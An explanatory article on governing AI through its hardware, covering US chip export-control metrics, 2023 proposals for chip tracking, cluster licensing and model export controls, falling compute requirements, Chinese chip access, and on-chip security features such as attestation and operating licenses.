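# Tracking AI training hardware and software: chip security features, licensing of GPUs and computing clusters, and software export controls

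## Training chips, clusters and the law that governs their export

Developers train the largest artificial-intelligence (AI) models on thousands of specialized chips at once. Only a few companies can design or make these chips, which has made them attractive to regulate. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. Since 2023 researchers and US officials have also considered building security functions into the chips, tracking their location, requiring licenses for large computing clusters, and controlling exports of trained models.

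### How chips train a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random. A training program runs a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next fragment of a word. The program measures how far off the predictions were, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have helped, and adjusts all the weights a little. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. At the end the developer saves the weights, which are the product of the training. A hundred billion weights at 16 bits each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

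Nearly all the work of training an AI model is multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb of about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

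An AI chip is a data-center processor built for this arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 and has since released faster chips. The H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At full speed, one H100 would need about 190 years to complete the run just described, while 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about 18 days.

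The chips in a computing cluster can train a model together only if they work as one machine. Each chip holds a slice of the weights, handles a slice of the text, or both, and after every batch the chips have to pool their corrections before the next batch can begin. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so the networking between chips determines how much of their nominal speed a training run can use.

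Running a finished model, called inference, is less demanding than training one. It takes about two operations per weight for each fragment of text, with no need to pool corrections to the weights, and a single server is often enough. But the same chip does both jobs, so an export rule based on the chip restricts companies that only want to run a chatbot as well as those that want to train a frontier model.

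### How regulators measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, needed a number that would separate AI chips from ordinary ones. Its first attempt, in 2022, multiplied trillions of operations per second by bit length, and exporters complained that nobody had defined an "operation". In the revised rule of October 2023, BIS (2023) replaced it with total processing performance (TPP):

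TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count that step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the datasheet figure. The bit length is the larger of the bit lengths of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

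For the H100 the datasheet figure of 989 trillion operations per second corresponds to about 494.5 MacTOPS, at 16 bits:

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The formula includes bit length because chips run faster at lower precision. At 8 bits the H100 runs about twice as fast as at 16 bits, at roughly 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 again gives about 15,800. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Some chips can skip zeros in a matrix, and Nvidia advertises a rate about twice as high for that case. To avoid inflated figures, BIS bases TPP only on the rate for dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing.

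The main threshold in the 2023 rule was a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

Buyers could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, examined more than 100 chips against the 2023 rule and suggested that officials had wanted a TPP threshold of 1,600 for this reason. On its own, that threshold would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued data-center chips, so BIS added a second measure, performance density. This is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those made with modern three-dimensional transistors, and it is a rough proxy for how advanced the chip is. Under the rule, a data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more fell under the strictest controls if its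 performance density was at least 5.92. Gaming chips faced lighter controls, and only if their TPP was at least 4,800.

The 2022 rule's other difficulty was its limit on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Link speed was a sensible thing to measure, since the chips in a cluster work together by exchanging data. Nvidia responded, legally, with products for the Chinese market that stayed under the limit. BIS concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and, as CSET recounts, dropped the criterion. This was an early example of a recurring problem in this field, which is that companies can design products to stay within any published threshold.

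BIS still uses total processing performance (TPP) to set export thresholds for chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

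### What export control law covers

BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* explains the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to companies abroad. The EAR cover "items", which include physical goods, software and technology (know-how, such as design files). Anything produced in the United States is subject to them. So are foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, and some foreign products made with US technology, software or equipment. That last group matters most here because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's leading chips. A chip can be subject to US law without ever having been in the United States, and it stays subject to it however many times it changes hands.

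Most goods subject to the EAR do not need an export license, which is the government's permission to send an item abroad or pass it on once it is there. To find out whether an item needs one, an exporter has to establish what it is, where it is going, who will use it, and for what.

Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number. The first digit gives a broad category (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A is equipment, D is software, E is technology). AI chips fall under 3A090. 4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain at least one chip above the main 3A090 limits, so that exporters can't avoid the control by putting the chip in a server first. Items that don't match any entry on the control list go into a residual class, EAR99, and can usually be exported without a license.

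The size of a cluster has little effect on whether its hardware falls under 3A090 or 4A090. When a company asked how 4A090 related to an older entry for powerful computers, BIS answered that 3A090 and 4A090 are based on the performance of a single chip, while the older entry adds up performance across chips. 3A090 does count several chips on one circuit board together, but it does not add up performance across boards, so a server with eight H100s and a hall with ten thousand of them contain items of the same class. BIS addressed large machines separately in October 2022, with a control on certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China (BIS, 2022). That control depends on what the buyer means to build, which an exporter may not be able to find out.

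BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. These are the restricted countries. The user can matter as much as the destination. Under the 2023 rules, CSET expected BIS to refuse a license for H100s going to a Saudi Arabian subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but to approve one for a Saudi Arabian subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. In some cases, a license exception lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a license.

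The law also distinguishes the ways an item can move:

- An export, under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as well, and lawyers call this a deemed export. Releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, does not.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
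- An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, as BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines it.

If a US distributor sends a server full of H100s to a data center in Malaysia, that is an export. If the data center then sells the server to a company in Shanghai, that is a reexport, and if it sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Any of the three can require a license. Diversion occurs when a controlled chip ends up in a place or with a user that its authorization does not cover.

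If the data center keeps the server and rents it by the hour to the company in Shanghai, the chips neither move nor change owner. This is remote access, and it fits poorly into terms written for shipping physical goods. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers based outside the restricted countries, including American providers.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided more than $52 billion for the US semiconductor industry. The Commerce Department's CHIPS offices run the factory subsidies and research programs that the act pays for. They award grants and attach conditions to them, while BIS, also part of the department, issues export licenses and does not fund laboratories. A proposal to invent a new security function for chips would therefore naturally go to the CHIPS offices, and a proposal to require that function on every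 exported chip would go to BIS. When a commenter raised the act in 2023, BIS replied that the most effective policy both restricts China's access to key technologies where security demands it and promotes US and allied leadership.

### The proposals of April 2023

Two documents published two days apart brought the separate ideas together.

Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant maker that funded much of the research on AI risk, and sat on the board of the AI developer Anthropic. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published on April 17, lists measures that he guessed would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. He stressed that the opinions were his own, that none of the ideas was original to him or ready to implement immediately, and that any of them might do more harm than good.

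Muehlhauser's first proposal was software export controls. To slow the spread of the most dangerous models, he wanted the government to control the export, to anyone, of "frontier" models above some threshold of capability or training compute, such as the amount of computing power $1 billion could buy at the time. He also wanted to restrict some access over the internet, because a customer who asks a large model enough questions can use the answers to train a smaller one that performs about as well.

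Security features on cutting-edge chips could check compliance with export controls and domestic rules, monitor a chip's activity without exposing trade secrets, limit its use (for example, by restricting its links to other chips) or shut it down remotely in an emergency. Muehlhauser thought that firmware updates could add such features to chips already in use, though some would resist tampering better if designers built them into the silicon.

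The third idea was to track chips above a threshold, perhaps the one from the October 2022 export controls, and to require a license for bringing large numbers of them together. This was meant to keep anyone from assembling a dangerous cluster without the government's knowledge. The other rules depended on it, since a developer with undeclared chips could ignore them.

Two more of his ideas concerned hardware. One was to require a license to develop frontier models. The other was a way to stop large clusters quickly. He preferred a simple power switch with no network connection, because a cyberattack could disable a remote shutdown. The remaining seven ideas dealt with information security, model testing, research funding, antitrust law, incident reports and liability.

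Muehlhauser omitted hardware export controls because they already existed, but noted that they might be a necessary complement, since the controls on chipmaking equipment help preserve a single supply chain to which later rules could apply. He also omitted subsidies for chip manufacturing, which the CHIPS offices provide. He had come to suspect, weakly, that these subsidies do net harm by bringing powerful AI closer.

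On April 19 Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation and a former White House official, testified about national security before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. To keep advanced AI from "bad actors", Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed combining strong export controls on leading chips and chipmaking equipment with licenses for benign uses of chips "that can be remotely throttled if need be". Throttling, or slowing a chip from a distance, is attractive because an exporter could supply a foreign hospital or university, and someone could still slow the chips if they turned up in a weapons laboratory.

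He also asked the Defense Department to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry, to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips for clusters, 10²⁷ bit operations for training runs and 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights) for models. If bit operations are counted as in TPP, by multiplying the number of operations by their bit length, 1,000 H100s at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁷. Companies would thus have had to report many clusters too small for the training runs that worried him, which makes sense if the aim is to learn who is accumulating chips before they have enough for such runs.

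Matheny proposed that Defense Department contracts require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks before customers train large models. These checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Contracts with AI developers would require the same checks, plus strong cybersecurity to prevent theft of the models.

The last hardware item was microelectronic controls embedded in AI chips to prevent the development of large models without security safeguards. Matheny listed these among the "moon shots" in which the department should invest. Muehlhauser made the stronger claim that firmware updates could provide much of this control on existing chips. The disagreement over how close the technology is has continued since the two documents appeared.

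Muehlhauser and Matheny both proposed measures for chips and clusters, but Muehlhauser wanted to require permission where Matheny wanted to require reports. Only Muehlhauser proposed export controls on models. These controls would have applied even to buyers in friendly countries, because he feared the models themselves, while Matheny's measures depend much more on who is buying. The Commerce Department later studied parts of these proposals, and members of Congress wrote one part into a bill, the Chip Security Act.

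| Acts on | Main instruments | Meant to prevent | In the April 2023 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | Export licenses, security features, tracking | Chips reaching prohibited users, or working for them | Muehlhauser: features, tracking. Matheny: export controls, throttling, embedded controls |
| The cluster | Reports, licenses, power cutoffs | Large training runs that the government cannot see or stop | Muehlhauser: licenses, cutoffs. Matheny: reports |
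| The user | Know-your-customer checks, end-user rules | Hostile developers renting what they cannot buy | Matheny: checks by cloud providers and AI developers |
| The software | Export controls on trained models | The spread of dangerous models | Muehlhauser: controls on exports to anyone |

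## The argument for controlling AI through its hardware

Muehlhauser and Matheny proposed rules for chips and clusters without arguing at length that hardware was the right thing to regulate. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, supplied the argument. The 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities, and signing the paper did not commit them to every claim in it. In outline, they argued:

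1. The most capable AI models need very large amounts of computing power.
2. Governments can detect that computing power, keep people from using it, and measure it.
3. A few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them, so a rule has to reach only a few places.
4. A government that controls the chips can therefore see who is developing frontier AI, influence who gets to do so, and enforce rules on them.

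The record up to 2023 clearly showed AI developers' need for computing power. They doubled the computing power used for notable AI systems about every six months, increasing it about 350 million times in 13 years. The amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Companies kept paying because the results were predictable. A model's errors on its training task fall along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and weights.

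Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Chips are also easy to withhold, since a chip's capacity is finite and whoever holds it can unplug it. Algorithms are much harder to withhold, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Regulators can count chips and read their speed off a datasheet, while nobody has a good measure of researchers' talent. The chip supply also depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. Only the Dutch company ASML made the lithography machines TSMC needed, and Nvidia designed over 90 percent of data-center GPUs.

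Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, found that the AI chip supply chain was still extremely concentrated and that most of the world's AI computing power was still in relatively few large data centers. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development. He cautioned that the number of untracked chips matters as well as their share, because a small share of a very large total may be enough for a big training run.

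Sastry and colleagues thought that regulating harmful uses, as regulators do in most industries, would not be enough for the most dangerous AI models. They reasoned that anyone with a stolen or published copy can run the model on relatively few chips, and that a single use, such as designing a pathogen, could do great harm. But they conceded that some dangerous capabilities take little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Other researchers stripped the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2 Chat using only $200 and one GPU. The argument for controlling hardware therefore covers only the dangers from very large general models.

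### Falling computing needs

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, so reaching the same capability takes less computing over time.

Take the model from the previous section, which 10,000 H100s could train in about 18 days. Suppose a government watches every cluster of more than 1,000 chips, the size at which Matheny wanted companies to report. If the computing needed for that capability falls threefold a year, an 18-day run needs about 3,300 chips after one year and 1,100 after two, and drops below 1,000 after 25 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has nearly the same example, with 10,000 H100s in 2022 becoming about 1,000 in 2024. In general, a fixed threshold holds for

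t = ln(M) / ln(r) years

where M is the margin (how many times more computing the capability needs today than the threshold allows) and r is the factor by which the need falls each year.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 | Margin of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months | 75 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months | 46 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

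A developer willing to use 1,000 H100s for about 180 days could complete the original run without better algorithms. A threshold on total operations would cover this case, but inspectors would find it harder to check than a count of chips.

All three rates in the table come from published estimates. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 analysis by the research group Epoch AI of language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another threefold figure that researchers derived from the falling prices of open models. These three estimates are close, but Amodei's is a guess and the other two measure different things.

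Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the sixfold rate with funding from Google DeepMind. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

C = k ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of operations in training, k is how strongly capability rises with extra computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The computing needed for a fixed C then falls each year by a factor of exp(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly gain in b. With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, that factor is about six. Because k is in the exponent, modest errors in it change the result greatly, and Ho and colleagues could estimate it from only three generations of Meta's Llama models. One generation gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly fall, and another gave a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. Their full range for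 the yearly factor is 1 to 50. At a factor of 1, the computing needed would not fall at all, so the threshold would never need lowering.

The fastest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that each reached that level with less training computation than any before, and averages the slopes using subjective weights. By this estimate, the computation needed halves every two months. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, its author preferred the median slope, which outliers affect less, and a commenter found a fall of 16 to 26 times a year reasonable, if perhaps slightly high. A fast rate also helps MIRI's argument that governments have little time left. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, puts the rate at "several times" a year and possibly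 ten or more.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small developers gain less from algorithmic progress. The 2024 Epoch analysis implied a total efficiency gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period, and added published results, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. They attributed most of the remainder to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing. Even a hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold margin would last more than five years. But their largest model had 29 million weights, so the conclusion about big models depends on extrapolation.

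### Training across many sites

If the chips in a cluster could pool their corrections less often than after every batch, they could use slower links, and several small sites could train a model that now needs one large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two forms of this training. In distributed training, one organization coordinates distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community contributes computing power without a central coordinator. The paper's example is the model INTELLECT-1.

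GPT-4.5's training across several large data centers does little to weaken the case for hardware controls. A government can find several such sites about as easily as one, and a single company is responsible for all of them. Decentralized training is a bigger problem, because no site has to be large enough to attract attention. Sastry and colleagues expected such projects to still need enormous resources, but training methods are becoming better suited to them. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs fewer updates between devices and so suits scattered hardware.

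Spreading a training run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so limits on who can buy chips still work, but limits on cluster size become less effective. Barnett suggested capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He admitted that a lower size limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive, and that competent adversaries might fool the internet providers.

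### Computing at the time of use

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question. A "reasoning" model works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers can also have a model produce many answers and keep the best. Neither method adds to the computing used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both among the ways around a training threshold, along with distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers) and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a rule based on detecting heavy use of models would become outdated in the same way, because the computing needed for a highly capable answer also falls over time.

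This is a serious gap in a rule about training runs, but it matters less for a rule about chips, because the same chips are used to train and run models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that heavy users may have to go to cloud providers, who could run know-your-customer checks on them. Barnett made a similar point: if a model becomes dangerous only with a lot of computing power, it may need a large cluster that is already monitored. Neither point applies to a model that is dangerous on a few chips.

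### Chinese models and Chinese chips

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual counterexample to the claim that frontier AI needs large numbers of the best chips. By its own account, it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s in about two months. The H800, one of the chips Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 limit on link speed, does arithmetic as fast as an H100, and DeepSeek's engineers found ways to work around its slower links. V3 is good evidence that BIS was right to drop link speed as a criterion, but weaker evidence that computing power no longer matters, because the cluster was twice Matheny's reporting threshold and DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

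Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission in April that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the US leaders. That gap is smaller than the shortage of chips would suggest. A developer that had a tenth of the leader's computing power and relied on general algorithmic progress to catch up would be 25 months behind at the threefold annual rate, and 7 months behind even at the sixtyfold rate. Either Chinese developers use more than a tenth of the leader's computing power for each model, or they have other help. Lohn, who leads a research team at CSET, mentioned that smugglers have brought in restricted chips and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have all accused Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs. He also thought that the Chinese companies were offering free models that are good enough for many uses rather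 than trying to beat the best American ones.

Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to advanced chips their major constraint.

He also gave estimates of the hardware gap:

- In quality, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith took these figures from the Council on Foreign Relations. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trails the H100 from 2022.
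- In quantity, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. Its figure for the United States was 6.89 million, which presumably includes chips that factories in Taiwan make for American designers. Huawei's share would be roughly 1 to 2 percent of that.

These numbers come from people arguing for a policy. Feith was asking senators to pass bills that would tighten export controls, and the Council's article concludes that the controls should stay. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, has the opposite interest. But even if the Institute for Progress has underestimated Huawei's output by a factor of five, Huawei would make at most about an eighth of the US total.

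It is harder to say whether controls preserve this gap in the long run. Sastry and colleagues worried that denying China chips would strengthen its incentive to build its own supply chain, beyond the reach of US rules. Feith answered that China's drive for self-reliance predates the controls, and that China came to dominate industries such as solar panels and batteries, where the United States never imposed comparable controls. These examples show that China pursues self-reliance even without export controls, but controls could still add to the effort. Feith's better evidence is that the Netherlands has kept the lithography machines from China since 2019, which has helped to hold back China's production of advanced chips.

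### What hardware controls can still achieve

Sastry and colleagues answered the problem of falling computing needs by arguing that better algorithms also help the leading developers, who use the savings to train more capable models. On this view, the cost of training the most advanced models rises even as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Spending since then fits this argument. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so training runs may be growing more slowly than total spending.

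Chips also limit research, since developers have to test their ideas, but how much is disputed. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances took a great deal of computing to develop and prove. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and finds that developers could have made half of them with no more than eight H100s. Both findings can be true if the innovations that needed little computing are mostly the minor ones. Still, Barnett concluded that caps on computing would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so a threshold would keep eroding even under strict controls.

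It is easier to show that a chip shortage limits deployment. A popular model needs thousands of chips to serve its users, and most AI computing already goes to running models. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of whatever models it has, which matters when profit or danger grows with the number of copies.

Despite these objections, hardware controls can still limit who builds the best models for as long as those models need the most chips. A developer without a large supply of advanced chips is unlikely to build the best model, and governments can find out who has such a supply. Such control suits Matheny's aims better than Muehlhauser's, because hardware controls only delay the spread of any fixed capability. At a tenfold margin, published central estimates of the delay range from about seven months to two years, though the uncertainty around them is much wider.

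The delay also applies only to developers who train their own models. Everyone else can download an open model, and the top ones have weights of only about a terabyte. Chinese companies now lead in open models, according to Lohn. If those models are about half a year behind the leading American ones, a user who is content with them is delayed by only about half a year.

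## What a chip security feature is

Controls on chips are hard to enforce after the sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials can reliably find out who holds an AI chip once it has gone abroad. CNAS and others have proposed building some of the checks into the chip.

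A chip security feature is a function in a chip's hardware or firmware that proves something about the chip or restricts its use. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip and controls its basic operation. Researchers also call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms or on-chip governance mechanisms.

Consumer products already contain chip security features. On an iPhone they keep the owner from installing unauthorized apps, and some multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Both restrict the device's owner, as a feature for enforcing export controls would have to. But a company or government that wants to train a large model will try much harder to get around such a feature than someone who wants to cheat at a game.

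### Four kinds of feature

Each kind of chip security feature does one of four things. It can prove a chip's identity, report its location, report its use, or restrict its use. For example, if a US distributor legally sells a server full of H100s to a data center in Malaysia, a feature that proves the chips' identity will not report their location.

Each H100 can prove that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running Nvidia's own firmware, but this doesn't show where the chip is or who owns it. The proof would be the same if a data center had resold the server to a company in Shanghai.

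A location feature could reveal the move, for instance by timing the chip's replies to a trusted server. It would also need proof of the chip's identity, since otherwise another chip might be sending the replies. If the data center instead kept the server containing the chip and rented it to the company in Shanghai, the location report would be accurate but would reveal nothing about the customer.

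A meter that counts a chip's operations would record how much the chip was used. It could show that a server had run at full speed for a month, but the count alone would not show where the server was or whether its user was training a model or serving a chatbot. The meter would not prevent either use.

An operating license does restrict use. It is a signed digital permission that a chip needs to run, or to run at full power, and when it expires, the chip stops or slows down. But the issuer has to know which licenses to renew. If the company in Shanghai applied in the Malaysian data center's name, its chips would keep working. CNAS therefore suggested basing licensing decisions on some form of verification, such as a location check.

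### The building blocks

All four kinds rely on the same few security techniques, most of which the computer industry developed for other purposes.

Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 during manufacture, including a private key unique to that chip. A private key is a long secret number that the chip can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot feasibly forge one. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the safest arrangement as having the chip generate its own key pair, so that no copy of the private key ever exists outside it. Anyone with a copy could sign messages as that chip from anywhere.

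Secure boot lets a chip run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Nvidia signs every firmware release with its own key. When the chip powers up, a small security processor checks the signature before letting the firmware run. If anyone has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip does not start.

A signature check alone doesn't block old firmware, because the signature stays valid even if Nvidia later finds a flaw in the firmware. Rollback protection addresses this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. Once the number is 7, the chip refuses version 6. The number rises only when someone installs an update that raises it, so a chip whose owner never updates can keep running old versions.

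Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and of the firmware it runs. As the chip starts up, it computes short digital fingerprints, called measurements, of its firmware and important settings. It signs a report of these measurements with its private key on request.

Confidential computing protects data while a chip processes it. The chip sets aside an area, called a trusted execution environment, that the data center's own software cannot read. Nvidia released this function for the H100 in 2023, mainly for customers who want to process sensitive data on rented machines. O'Gara and colleagues think it could be useful in regulation because an auditor could test a model without seeing its weights, while the developer could not see the tests. On the H100, however, the owner can leave confidential computing off. Switching it on disables the chip's performance counters, which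 some researchers hope to use for metering.

The remaining block is physical. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection:

- Tamper-evident hardware does not prevent an attack, but an inspector can quickly see that one has happened.
- Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, though not for all.
- Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for example by deleting its keys.
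- Tamper-proof hardware is beyond the means of every attacker who matters.

### An attestation exchange

Suppose the distributor wants to check one of the H100s in Malaysia. A developer on Nvidia's forum outlined the procedure in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The distributor's software generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to the data center as a challenge.
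2. The server there passes the nonce to the GPU's driver, the program through which the server controls the chip. The driver asks a processor on the GPU for a report.
3. That processor collects the measurements, adds the nonce and signs the whole with the chip's private key.
4. The server sends back the signed report and the chip's certificate.
5. The distributor's software checks that the certificate leads back to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia service whether it is still good. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the status that comes back can be good, revoked or unknown. This query has a nonce of its own, so that nobody can pass off an old "good" as a new one.
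6. With the public key from the certificate, the software verifies the signature on the report. It also confirms that the report contains the nonce from step 1, which rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
7. It compares the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for each release of its firmware and driver.

If everything matches, the distributor knows that a genuine H100 with unmodified Nvidia firmware produced the report after the challenge went out.

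Attestation, which Nvidia describes as independent confirmation that a system is authentic and unmodified, is independent of the data center but not of Nvidia. Nvidia made the chip, issued its certificate, decides which certificates to revoke and publishes the reference values. Even Intel's verification service forwards evidence about an Nvidia GPU to Nvidia's service, and returns no result if that service is down. A government that used attestation to enforce export controls would therefore depend on a company with a financial interest in selling more chips.

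The exchange also needs the data center's cooperation. Broken, unplugged and smuggled chips look the same from outside because none of them replies. The distributor can pressure an owner to respond only if a contract, a law or a feature that restricts use imposes some consequence for not responding.

### What current chips have and what they lack

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) made the fullest early case for using these blocks to enforce export controls. It found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) quotes an Nvidia product brief that lists secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys for the H100.

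CNAS wanted a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license. CNAS thought moderate effort could close most of the gaps. Protecting the module against an owner with physical access would be harder, and CNAS estimated that it would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

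In April 2026 Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, repeated that estimate unchanged in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. More than two years had passed, so either the firms had barely started or they had published little about it. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated how ready each one was. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to implementation. His ratings can be rearranged by the four kinds of feature:

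| Kind of feature | Mechanism | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proves identity | Attestation linked to a regulator's licenses | Near-term on existing commercial hardware; requires R&D if it must withstand a state with physical access |
| Reports location | Timing a chip's replies | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Reports use | Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
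| Restricts use | Off-switches and licenses enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Restricts use | Limits built into chips on their links to other chips | Speculative |

Ansari rated nothing in the table as currently deployable. The mechanisms that did get that rating, such as billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection, all work from outside the chip. Nvidia already offers attestation, but Ansari was rating its use in a licensing scheme, which is a further step.

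The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of the literature, not on tests, and some of that literature goes out of date quickly. Ansari reported, from a 2025 paper, that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, which would exclude any large training run. That may have changed, because Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announced software that collects attestation evidence from Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs and from the switches that connect GPUs.

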